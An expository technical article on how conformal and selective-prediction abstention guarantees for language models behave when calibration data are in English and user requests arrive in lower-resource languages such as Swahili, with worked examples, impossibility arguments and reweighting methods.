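# Abstention guarantees for language models when the language of the input changes

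## What an abstention guarantee promises

A language model abstains when it gives no answer of its own because it is too uncertain. Usually, the system answers a request if the model's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the request to a person, which many papers call deferral. Statistical methods can use labelled examples to set a threshold that carries a guarantee, for instance that at most 5% of the answers will be wrong. The guarantee holds if later requests resemble those examples. A developer whose users write in many languages will be tempted to use English examples, because a threshold is cheapest to fit on English data, as Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) point out in *XDecideBench*.

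Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, give an example of how a single threshold can treat the same request differently across languages. They used gpt-6-luna through OpenAI's typed decision interface, in which the developer writes a question with a fixed list of options and the model returns a probability for each. The question was what the user wanted, with 59 options such as setting an alarm or playing music. The input was "hey siri what's the time", then the same request in Swahili ("hey siri saa ngapi") and in Javanese. The model chose the correct option all three times, with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. Under a threshold of 0.9, the system handles the English request itself and sends the other two to a person.

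In this example, the Swahili speaker loses some time because of the lower confidence, but no error results. A threshold can also fail more dangerously, when a model is confident and wrong. Thresholds may be set using English, or another language with plenty of data, and then applied to requests in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text or labelled data for training. How much of the guarantee remains depends on which guarantee was made, because the term covers several different statements.

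### Selective prediction

Answering only above a threshold is called selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule answers when the probability of the most likely label is high enough and rejects the input otherwise. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, an abstention has a loss of c, and the top label is correct with probability p. The expected loss from answering is 1 − p, so answering is better whenever p is above 1 − c. If an abstention is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold should be 0.9. This argument holds only if p is the true probability of being correct. A model's reported confidence is an estimate of p, and it may be a better estimate in one language than in another.

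Two numbers describe how a threshold performs. The answer rate is the share of requests that the system answers itself, and the selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 of those wrong, the answer rate is 60% and the selective error is 30/600, or 5%. The joint error is the share of all requests that the system answers wrongly, here 30/1,000, or 3%. It always equals the answer rate multiplied by the selective error, in this case 0.6 × 0.05.

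None of these numbers includes the correct answers that the system withheld, as it did for the Swahili request. Yao and colleagues calculate the share of requests with withheld correct answers by subtracting the share that the system answered correctly from the model's accuracy on all requests. If the model's top answer is right on 800 of the 1,000 questions and the system gave 570 right answers, then it withheld 230 correct answers and sent those questions to a person. Raising the threshold will usually lower the selective error and increase the number of correct answers withheld.

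### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed, takes a different route to abstention. Instead of asking whether the top answer is good enough, it returns a prediction set: the list of answers that it cannot rule out. The split version is the common one, because it does not retrain the model. It needs a trained model, a set of n labelled examples that played no part in training (the calibration data), and a nonconformity score, which says how badly an answer fits an input. In their survey, Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, give one minus the model's probability for the answer as the natural choice for a classifier. The user picks α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the correct answer. The procedure is then:

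1. For each calibration example, compute the score of its correct answer.
2. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − α)) and "ceil" means rounding up. This score is the threshold q.
3. For a new request, compute the score of every possible answer and keep those whose score is at most q.

With 19 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score. If q is 0.62, an option stays in the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.38. A finite q requires at least 9 examples at this α, because with 8, k would be 9 and there is no ninth score. With too few examples, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) sets q to infinity, so the set contains every option and the guarantee holds trivially.

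The common rule for turning sets into abstentions is to answer only when exactly one label remains. In the earlier example of the request for the time, q = 0.62. In English the correct option has 0.98 and the other 58 share 0.02, so one label remains and the system answers. In Javanese the best option has only 0.30, which is too low, so the set is empty and the system abstains. In Swahili the correct option stays in the set at 0.52. If a single rival holds 0.40 of the remaining 0.48, two labels remain and the system abstains, but if the 0.48 is spread thinly across the other labels, the system answers. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish abstentions on empty sets, where no label fits the input well, from abstentions on sets with several labels, where the model cannot decide between them. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) treats the rule more generally, letting the practitioner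 choose a maximum set size above which the system abstains.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires only that the calibration examples and the new request be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

Adding the new request to the 19 calibration examples gives 20 scores for correct answers, which we assume for now are all different. The new request's score exists, although we cannot compute it without knowing the correct answer. Because the 20 examples are exchangeable, this score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. If it is among the 18 smallest, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so the 18th smallest calibration score lies above it and the set includes the correct answer. If it is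 one of the two largest, at least 18 calibration scores lie below it and the set misses the correct answer. The chance of inclusion is therefore exactly 18/20, or 90%.

The argument holds for any model. A poor model often gives correct answers high scores, which raises q and makes the sets larger, but the sets still contain the correct answer as often as promised. Campos and colleagues also give an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) on the inclusion rate, so with 19 examples the rate lies between 90% and 95%. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a term to this limit for tied scores, which can raise the rate further. Ties matter in practice because gpt-6-luna rounds its probabilities to two decimals.

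Exchangeability is needed only for the claim that all 20 ranks are equally likely. If correct answers in Swahili tend to have higher scores than correct answers in English, a Swahili request will fall in the top ranks too often, and the 18/20 figure no longer follows.

### Four different promises

A developer who reads that a method "guarantees 90%" may have any of the following statements in front of them.

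| Promise | Statement |
|---|---|
| Set coverage on average | The prediction set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α |
| Joint error | The probability that the system answers and is wrong is at most α |
| Selective error | Among the requests that the system answers, the probability of a wrong answer is at most α |
| High-probability bound | With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration sample, the error rate on later requests is at most α |

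Split conformal prediction guarantees set coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer, only on average, in two senses. The first is an average over requests. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of the patients are white and 5% are Black. If set coverage is 92% for white patients and 62% for Black patients, the average is slightly over 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds. A service with 95% English traffic could likewise meet its guarantee with much lower coverage for its other users.

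The other average is over calibration samples. The 18/20 above is the chance of success before a developer draws the 19 examples, but the developer draws them only once and then keeps the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how set coverage varies between calibration samples when the examples are independent draws without ties. For 19 examples and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. This distribution implies that 42% of calibration samples give a threshold whose true set coverage is below 90%, and about 8% give one whose coverage is below 80%. With 1,000 examples, which Campos and colleagues call a reasonable size, the standard deviation falls to about one point.

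A high-probability bound deals with this variation directly by limiting the error rate in all but a small fraction of calibration samples, such as one in ten (δ = 0.1). Such a bound can apply to set coverage, joint error or selective error, giving a stricter form of each guarantee. The stricter form requires a more cautious threshold or a larger labelled sample, and labelled data is scarce in low-resource languages.

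Joint error is the share of all inputs that the model answers wrongly, while selective error is the share of its answers that are wrong, and the two lead to different decisions. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, note that earlier work on conformal abstention by Yadkori and colleagues bounded joint error. They consider selective error more useful, because a user can see whether the model answered and wants to know how far to trust that answer. That seems right for the user, but an operator who pays for each mistake may reasonably care about joint error instead.

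Xu and colleagues use Bayes' rule to derive their own bound. The chance that an answer is correct, given that the system answered, equals the share of correct answers that clear the threshold, multiplied by the model's accuracy and divided by the answer rate. In the running example this is (570/800) × 0.8 / 0.6, or 95%, which matches a selective error of 5%. To obtain a guarantee, they replace the share that clears the threshold with a lower limit and the answer rate with an upper limit. But they estimate the accuracy from the share of correct answers in the calibration sample, without allowing for sampling error, so with few labelled examples the result is weaker than the word "guarantee" suggests.

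### What the one-label rule controls

The one-label rule bounds the joint error, which is the probability that the system answers and is wrong. The system answers only when the set contains one label, so if the answer is wrong, the set missed the correct label. The set misses the correct label with probability at most α, so the joint error is also at most α.

Selective error is joint error divided by the answer rate, so it can exceed α even when joint error does not. Suppose the joint error is at its permitted limit of 3%. The selective error is then 5% if the system answers 60% of requests and 10% if it answers 30%. If it answers only 3%, every answer can be wrong without breaching the guarantee. In languages where a model is less confident, the rule will usually answer fewer requests, so the same limit on joint error permits a larger share of its answers to be wrong.

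Mehrtens and colleagues describe two extreme cases with two labels and set coverage of 90%. The first system returns a single correct label for 80% of inputs, a single wrong label for 10%, and both labels for the other 10%. The second returns both labels for 90% of inputs and a single wrong label for 10%. Both systems meet the 90% coverage guarantee. If a system answers only when it returns a single label, the first has a selective error of 10/90, about 11%, while the second is wrong every time it answers.

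For two labels there is an exact formula. An empty set always misses the correct answer, a set with both labels never does, and a one-label set misses when its label is wrong. If misses occur with probability exactly α, then α equals the share of empty sets plus the share of one-label sets times their error rate. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues rearrange this to obtain

selective error = (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets.

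With more than two labels, a set of several labels can also miss, which uses up part of α, so the right-hand side becomes an upper limit. A developer can estimate the two-label formula by counting sets, without any new labels. If α = 0.1 and 1,000 new inputs produce 20 empty sets and 800 one-label sets, the estimate is (100 − 20)/800, or 10%. This estimate depends on misses still occurring at the rate α. If a change of language made them more frequent, the developer could not tell from the counts. Even without any change of language, the formula is exact only in an idealised setting where the correct label arrives after every prediction. For a fixed calibration set, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive a high-probability bound with two parameters, and they point out that earlier papers had skipped this adjustment.

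This difficulty is a selection problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a guarantee over all inputs can fail on the inputs that a data-dependent rule selects. Their remedy is to compute the threshold from only the calibration examples that the same rule would have selected. This restores set coverage among the selected inputs, but it does not by itself ensure that each set contains one label.

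*Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) reaches a related conclusion from the opposite direction. Any conformal method can be turned into a selective one by emptying every prediction set that does not contain exactly one label. The usual criterion, set coverage, counts an empty set as a miss, so it treats abstentions the same as wrong answers. In the running example, the 30 wrong answers and 400 abstentions make 430 misses, so set coverage is 57%, although 95% of the answers the system gives are right. Requiring 90% set coverage would force the system to answer most of the inputs it now abstains on.

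The one-label rule still often does well in experiments. *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-13B, an early open language model, on exam questions in 16 subjects with α = 0.1. Answers from one-label sets were clearly more accurate than the model's answers overall, and in most subjects close to 90% of them were correct. Mehrtens and colleagues also found that one-label sets were more reliable than average on images of skin lesions. They attribute this to the network's confidence, which happened to be higher on easier images, and not to the conformal procedure. On their reading, picking the most confident predictions directly would have worked as well.

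### Two measures of confidence

How well a threshold works therefore depends on the confidence signal, which researchers judge by its probability calibration and its AUROC. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. (This sense of calibration is different from the calibration data used to set a conformal threshold.) Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold separates correct from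 wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means that confidence ranks them no better than chance.

A small example shows the difference between ECE and AUROC. A model gives confidence 0.9 to 400 answers, of which 340 are correct, and confidence 0.6 to 600 answers, of which 390 are correct. Accuracy is 85% in the first group and 65% in the second, so confidence differs from accuracy by 5 points in each group and the ECE is 0.05. The AUROC is 0.62, since many wrong answers share a confidence level with correct ones. Squaring every reported probability turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.36. The ECE rises to 0.19, but the AUROC stays at 0.62 because squaring doesn't change the order of the answers.

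Squaring also leaves conformal sets unchanged, because the threshold moves with the scores. Other distortions would change the sets but not the guarantee, since its proof uses the ranks of the scores and doesn't require them to be probabilities. A conformal set can therefore be valid even when the underlying confidence is badly calibrated. A poor score does make the sets larger, which lowers the answer rate.

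Good calibration does not ensure that a threshold is useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues mention that a constant prediction can be perfectly calibrated. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8 for every answer has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 rejects every answer, a threshold of 0.75 accepts every answer with a selective error of 20%, and no threshold accepts only some of them. Reported ECE values also need caution, because binned ECE can be arbitrarily far from the exact value. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, ECE ranged from 1% in high school biology to 7% in marketing, yet in most subjects the gap between confidence and accuracy was significant at particular confidence levels.

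The same distinction explains how one threshold can serve speakers of different languages unequally without any miscalibration. Imagine a model that reports 0.95 confidence on most English requests and is right on 95% of them, and reports 0.8 on most Swahili requests and is right on 80% of them. Its ECE is zero in both languages, but with a threshold of 0.9 it answers most of the English requests and almost none of the Swahili ones. Yao and colleagues observe that calibration may require lower confidence in a language where the model is less accurate.

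### Two meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" has two meanings in this literature, so readers need to check which one each paper uses. In work on conformal prediction, including that of Campos and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues, it means set coverage. In work on selective prediction it means the answer rate, and Yao and colleagues use it this way throughout their paper, including in the title. A coverage of 90% can therefore mean that the set of candidate answers contains the correct one nine times out of ten, or that a person has to handle one request in ten.

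A single paper can involve both meanings. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which inputs to accept and another to build prediction sets for them, and it uses "coverage" for the accepted share. Other names for the same quantities add to the confusion. Xu and colleagues call the answer rate "participation", and Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report its complement as the "reject rate". Šuppa and Kopčan also use "valid-output coverage" for the share of requests to which a model returned a usable output.

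## Why the guarantee breaks when the language changes

A developer who calibrates on English keeps one number, the threshold q. For a Swahili request, the prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's nonconformity score is at most q. Set coverage in Swahili is therefore F(q), where F is the cumulative distribution of correct answers' scores in Swahili, which the English data do not determine.

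If the correct answer's score is within the earlier threshold of 0.62 on 70% of Swahili requests, coverage is 70%, not the 90% the developer aimed for by choosing α = 0.1. Coverage could also be close to zero, or could exceed 90% if the model did better in Swahili than in English. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, point out that without further assumptions nobody can tell in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high. A selective-prediction threshold has the same problem, because its error rate depends on how confidence and correctness are related in the new language.

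Two of their experiments show the size of the effect outside language. The first used records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. With a target of 90%, conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the values in their original order. After the researchers shuffled the records, which makes them exchangeable, it covered 89.9%. The second experiment is closer to a change of language because it calibrates on one group and predicts for another. When the standard method used US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the vote everywhere else, it covered only 74%.

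### A limit on the loss

Barber and colleagues also prove that coverage cannot fall far if the two distributions are similar. They measure similarity by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For split conformal prediction with n calibration examples, the result is

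set coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1).

Here dᵢ is the distance between the joint distribution of all n + 1 scores and their joint distribution after swapping the new request with calibration example i. Under exchangeability, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If the examples are independent, dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the score distributions of one English example and one Swahili request. With d = 0.05, the loss is at most 9.75 percentage points, so a 90% guarantee falls to about 80%.

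When all calibration examples come from one language, a shorter argument gives a better bound. Replacing the English distribution of the new request's score with the Swahili one changes the probability of any event by at most d, including the event that the set contains the correct answer. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − d, or 85% in this example.

The more general bound is useful when the calibration data mix languages, because the developer can fix a weight between 0 and 1 for each example in advance. Suppose the data contain 950 English examples, each at a distance of 0.2 from Swahili, and 50 Swahili examples. With equal weights, the bound allows a loss of up to 34 points. Giving each English example a weight of 0.05 reduces this to 17 points, but leaves far fewer effective examples for setting the threshold. If every weight is zero, the bound allows no loss, but the set contains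 every possible answer.

The bound can be useful because d compares the distributions of scores rather than texts. Hardly any sentence is both English and Swahili, so the distance between the two distributions of texts is close to 1, and a bound based on it would be useless. The scores could still have similar distributions. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the same point about high-dimensional data in general.

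Nobody can estimate d without labels in the new language, because d depends on the score of the correct answer. Without labels, a developer can compare the model's confidence in its top answers across languages, but a model can be equally confident in two languages and wrong more often in one of them. A developer with labelled Swahili examples hardly needs the bound, since they can count how often the sets contain the correct answer. Barber and colleagues accept that their result is useful only where prior knowledge suggests that the distance is small. The result explains why slight differences do little harm, but it cannot certify an English threshold for Swahili.

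### Three kinds of change

The guarantee can break when the mix of languages changes, even if the model behaves the same in each language. Suppose a developer sets one threshold on pooled data from all of a service's languages. High-resource languages make up 80% of the traffic and have set coverage of 93%, while low-resource languages make up 20% and have coverage of 78%. Average coverage is 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 78% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds, even though sets miss the correct answer three times as often for users of low-resource languages. If those languages grow to half of the traffic, average coverage falls to 85.5%.

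Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the mechanism with a similar two-group example. If the group with lower scores is over-represented in the calibration data, it lowers the threshold, and the sets become too small for the other group. A developer who knows the new mix of groups can correct the average coverage by weighting the calibration examples, but coverage may still differ between the groups.

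Ideally, translation changes the text of a request but not its correct answer. The earlier request for the time had the same correct option in all three languages, but that option's score was 0.02 in English, 0.48 in Swahili and 0.70 in Javanese, where the set no longer included it.

Many multilingual test sets give each item the same label in every language. For XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, translators worked from English sentence pairs and the dataset kept the English labels. Šuppa and Kopčan use four suites built this way, so that a gap between languages reflects language and translation rather than content. Keeping the labels the same does not keep the threshold valid, because the threshold depends on the model's scores. On XNLI, Šuppa and Kopčan measured losses of set coverage both in languages with plenty of web text and in languages with little.

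Some questions have different correct answers in different places. Šuppa and Kopčan include RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that has the same 200 items in 38 locales. Three annotators from each locale rated every item, and the median rating serves as the correct label. On a five-level toxicity scale, the local label differed from the English one in 4,016 of 7,400 aligned pairs, or 54%. Across all eight questions about each item, 22% of the labels differed. That implies about 17% for the other seven questions, which ask about categories of harm on a three-level scale.

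These figures probably overstate how far communities disagree about toxicity, because two panels of three English speakers would also give different medians for some items, particularly on a five-level scale. Whatever causes the differences, a prediction set containing only the English toxicity label would include the local label in 46% of cases. A developer who translated an English test set and kept its labels would not notice the misses, because the test would count the English label as correct.

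### What unlabelled text cannot show

Unlabelled requests are not enough to repair the threshold without further assumptions, as a simple argument shows. This limitation matters because unlabelled requests are much easier to collect than labelled ones.

A service handles Swahili requests, each with K possible answers. Its developer has labelled English data, unlimited unlabelled Swahili requests, and the model's probabilities for all of them. The same data could come from either of two worlds. In world A the model's top answer is correct for every Swahili request, and in world B its second choice is always correct. Any rule based on these data answers equally often in both worlds. In world B every answer is wrong, so the joint error (the share of all requests answered wrongly) equals the answer rate. A rule that keeps joint error at or below α in both worlds can therefore answer at most a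 share α of requests. With α = 5% and 1,000 requests, it must on average send at least 950 to a person, even in world A, where all 1,000 answers would have been right.

The limit is stricter for selective error. Every answer in world B is wrong, so a rule that guarantees a selective error below 100% in both worlds can never answer.

The argument for prediction sets uses K worlds instead of two, one for each option on the list. In world j, option j is always correct, so valid coverage requires the set to include option j with probability at least 1 − α. The sets are the same in every world, so they must meet all K requirements at once. Adding the K probabilities gives the average size of the set, which must therefore be at least (1 − α)K. For the 59 options in the earlier example and α = 0.1, that is about 53 options. A useless procedure that returns the full list nine times in ten and an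 empty set otherwise reaches this minimum exactly.

The argument assumes that the developer has no labels in the target language, that any option could be correct for any request, and that the guarantee must hold whichever options are correct. The limit on the answer rate also assumes that the system always gives the model's top answer when it answers. A system that picks among K options at random can answer more often, up to a share αK/(K − 1) of requests. With two options this share is 2α, because a random pick is right half the time whichever option is correct.

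A model that does well in English is very unlikely to be in world B, where it ranks the correct answer second on every Swahili request. The limit shows that any trust in English thresholds for Swahili comes from a belief about how the two languages are related, and a proof would have to state that belief as an assumption. It does not imply that the thresholds will fail this badly.

Knowing the model's overall accuracy in the new language may also help little. Suppose the developer knows that the model is right on 80% of Swahili requests. The 20% it gets wrong could still be the requests where it is most confident. A rule that answers above a confidence threshold could then answer only 5% of requests if it had to keep joint error, the share of all requests that it answers wrongly, at 5%. The developer also needs some information about how accurate the confident answers are.

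### Related impossibility results

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of worlds to prove a result about coverage within each class, meaning among the requests that share a correct answer. Coverage within each class is a stronger requirement than average coverage. The two worlds have the same labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, but one class needs a higher threshold in the second.

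As an example of their construction, suppose 30% of requests fall in group A, where the model gives "set an alarm" a poor score. In the first world, "set an alarm" is the correct answer for 10% of all requests, none of them in group A. In the second world, it is also correct for everything in group A, so it is correct for 40% of all requests. Covering 90% of these requests allows misses on at most 4% of all requests, so the prediction sets must include "set an alarm" for at least 26 of the 30 percentage points in group A. A rule without labels can't distinguish the two worlds, so it must include "set an alarm" just as often in the first world, where that answer is never correct for group A.

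*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) proves a result for numerical predictions that is closer to the argument about joint error. If the past data and the current input stay the same but the distribution of the response can change, then for any procedure that returns bounded sets, some change makes the set miss the response with probability close to 1. Only the whole real line is safe, just as only a nearly full list of options is safe for a fixed question.

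The difficulty remains even under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of correct answers for a given input does not. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that, in this setting, no method can guarantee coverage from a finite sample with prediction sets of finite size unless the change in inputs or the relationship between inputs and answers is known. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) contains a similar result and explains that it no longer applies once the change in inputs is known.

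*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that valid conformal sets exist without exchangeability, but its general procedure needs the joint probability density of the calibration data and the new example, including the correct answers. A developer who knew this density for English and Swahili would already have the missing information.

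### Labels and linking assumptions

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a 2012 result by Ben-David and Urner that adapting a model to a new distribution is impossible in general without assumptions about how the old and new distributions are related. It concludes that a guarantee under arbitrary change requires either such assumptions or a model that does not act on every request. In the two-worlds argument, that model must abstain on at least a fraction 1 − α of requests.

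Labels in the target language avoid the problem. One labelled Swahili request is enough to tell world A from world B. If a developer has a sample of labelled Swahili requests that is exchangeable with later ones, the standard proof applies, with Swahili scores in place of English ones.

The labels can also arrive after the system has made its predictions. Fang's method uses each correct response, once known, to adjust the next set. It controls the average miss rate over time, not the miss rate of each set. A single change could make any bounded set miss, so the method must also start cautiously. With α = 0.1, the first nine sets must almost always be unbounded.

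The alternative is an assumption that links the languages. Han and colleagues list several under which their result would not apply, including covariate shift and label shift. Under label shift, the proportions of the correct answers change, but the distribution of requests for each answer stays the same. This would require requests for the time to have the same distribution of scores in English and Swahili. The scores of 0.02 and 0.48 in the example above give little reason to think they do, although a single example cannot settle the question.

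Under a linking assumption, *Certify or Refuse* (2026) uses unlabelled target inputs to certify a limit on selective error, or refuses to certify any threshold. It assumes that, given an input, the correct answers and the model's outputs follow the same distribution in both settings. It also assumes a bounded density ratio, meaning that no input is more than B times as likely among the new requests as in the calibration data. A Swahili sentence that could never occur in the English data violates this bound, so a developer would first need a representation of the text in which the two languages overlap. The first assumption would then mean roughly that sentences with the same representation have the same correct answer. The RTP-LX labels suggest that for toxicity this can fail even for exact translations, and unlabelled text would not reveal the failure.

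## Reweighting English calibration data for another language

Weighted conformal prediction changes how much each calibration example counts, so that a labelled sample from one population can set a threshold for another. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) for covariate shift, where only the inputs change. It needs no labels from the new population, only enough unlabelled requests to estimate how the inputs have changed. It can correct for a change in the mix of languages, but a developer with English labels and a log of Swahili requests would get useless prediction sets, because the labelled data contain no Swahili.

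### How the weights set the threshold

The weight of an input x is the density ratio w(x), which says how much more likely x is among the new requests than in the calibration data. An input that is twice as common among the new requests has a weight of 2. For calibration inputs X₁, …, Xₙ and a new request x, let W = w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x). The method then computes

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / W for calibration example i, and pₙ₊₁ = w(x) / W for the new request.

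Each calibration score receives the mass pᵢ. The score of the new request's correct answer is unknown, so the method places its mass, pₙ₊₁, at infinity. The threshold is the smallest value for which the total mass of scores at or below it reaches 1 − α. The rest works as in split conformal prediction. If all the weights are equal, each mass is 1/(n + 1) and the two methods give the same threshold.

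The proof changes one step of the ranking argument for the ordinary method. Suppose we see the n + 1 examples, including the correct answers, but do not know which one is the new request. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be the new one. Here, an example with weight 2 is twice as likely to be the new one as an example with weight 1, so example i is the new one with probability pᵢ. The new score therefore lies at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α, and moving the new score's mass to infinity cannot lower that threshold.

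This guarantee requires that correct answers to any given input have the same distribution in both populations, and that any input that can occur among the new requests can also occur in the calibration data. The developer needs to know the density ratio only up to a constant factor, which cancels in the formulas. The guarantee is still an average over requests, so with the one-label rule it limits the joint error but not the selective error.

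Unequal weights also make the calibration sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²),

where both sums run over the calibration examples. It equals n when all the weights are equal, and it approaches 1 when a single example holds almost all the weight.

In practice a developer has to estimate the density ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones and weight each input by p/(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the input is new. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a target of 90%. They created the shift by resampling the test data, so they knew the true ratio, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the values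 without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one. Weighted coverage varied more between repetitions than ordinary coverage did without the shift, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

In about 2% of cases, the random forest, one of the experiment's two classifiers, gave a probability of exactly 1 that an input was new, which makes the weight infinite. The researchers avoided this by keeping all probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. The problem matters for languages because a classifier that has to tell English sentences from Swahili ones would be close to certain almost every time.

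### When only the mix of languages changes

Weighting works well if the calibration data already contain every language and only their proportions change. Tibshirani and colleagues discuss a group variable, such as a person's ancestry, whose distribution changes while the distribution of the other inputs within each group stays the same. For a multilingual service, the group is the language. The density ratio is then the group's new share divided by its old one, which can be calculated without modeling the high-dimensional inputs.

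In the earlier service, low-resource languages grow from 20% to half of the traffic. If it has 800 calibration examples in high-resource languages and 200 in low-resource ones, each low-resource example gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each high-resource example gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The effective sample size is 1,000²/(200 × 2.5² + 800 × 0.625²) = 640, which is still ample. Average coverage over the new mix returns to at least 90%.

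*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that estimating the ratio from a sample that includes the calibration inputs can give a smaller variance in large samples than using the true ratio. The intuition is that if the sample happens to contain 220 low-resource examples instead of 200, the true weights give them 53% of the total weight, but weights based on the observed counts give them exactly 50%.

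### When the requests are all in Swahili

Suppose a developer has 950 English and 50 Swahili calibration examples, and every new request is in Swahili. Each English example has a weight of 0 because no new request is in English. Swahili makes up 5% of the calibration data and 100% of the requests, so if the 50 Swahili examples are typical of those requests, each has a weight of 20. Each Swahili example receives a mass of 20/(50 × 20 + 20) = 1/51, and the remaining 1/51 is placed at infinity. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 Swahili scores.

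Ordinary calibration on the 50 Swahili examples would give the same threshold, so the 950 English labels contribute nothing. The effective sample size is 1,000²/(50 × 20²) = 50. With so few examples, the true set coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across calibration samples.

If there are even fewer Swahili examples, the prediction sets become useless. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that the threshold is infinite exactly when the calibration examples' masses sum to less than 1 − α. With m Swahili examples they sum to m/(m + 1), so at α = 0.1 the developer needs at least nine, the same minimum as for ordinary calibration. With no Swahili examples, all the mass is at infinity and every prediction set contains all possible answers, so under the one-label rule the system abstains on every request.

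Replacing the true ratio with an estimate does not help much. Suppose the developer has 1,000 English examples and uses a classifier whose probabilities are limited to between 0.01 and 0.99. The classifier gives each English example a probability of 0.01 of being a new request, and gives the Swahili request 0.99. Each English example then has a weight of 1/99, for a total of about 10, while the Swahili request has a weight of 99. About 91% of the mass is at infinity, so the set still contains every answer.

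### Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to avoid these useless sets. They argue that density ratios are infeasible to estimate from raw text, and that a large shift gives the new request so much weight that the set fills up with every answer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each labelled source prompt and each unlabelled target prompt into a vector, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together.
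2. A classifier learns to tell source vectors from target vectors, and its odds, adjusted for the sizes of the two groups, give each calibration example a weight ŵᵢ.
3. A number λ replaces the weight of the new request. The default is the largest weight of any calibration example.
4. Example i receives the mass πᵢ = ŵᵢ/(ŵ₁ + … + ŵₙ + λ), and the mass at infinity is λ/(ŵ₁ + … + ŵₙ + λ). The threshold is the (1 − α) quantile, as before, and the same threshold serves every request from the target group.

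Replacing the request's own weight gives up the exact guarantee. What remains, if λ is at least as large as every ŵᵢ, is a bound like that of Barber and colleagues:

set coverage ≥ 1 − α − E[π₁d₁ + … + πₙdₙ].

Here dᵢ is the swap distance from the earlier bound, but conditional on the weights, which may now depend on the prompts. Under an independence assumption, Lin and colleagues replace dᵢ with twice the distance between the score distributions at the two prompts' embeddings. Coverage is then close to the target if the scores of the heavily weighted examples are distributed like the new request's score.

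The weights can reduce the loss only if some calibration examples resemble the new requests more than others do. If the score distribution at every English embedding is a distance of 0.2 from the distribution at the Swahili embedding, the bound allows a loss of up to nearly 40 points regardless of the weights.

The mass at infinity makes the sets more conservative. Lin and colleagues show that, with the default λ, this mass lies between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1), where n_eff is the effective sample size. For n_eff = 50, that is between 2% and 12%, and a mass above 10% makes the threshold infinite at α = 0.1.

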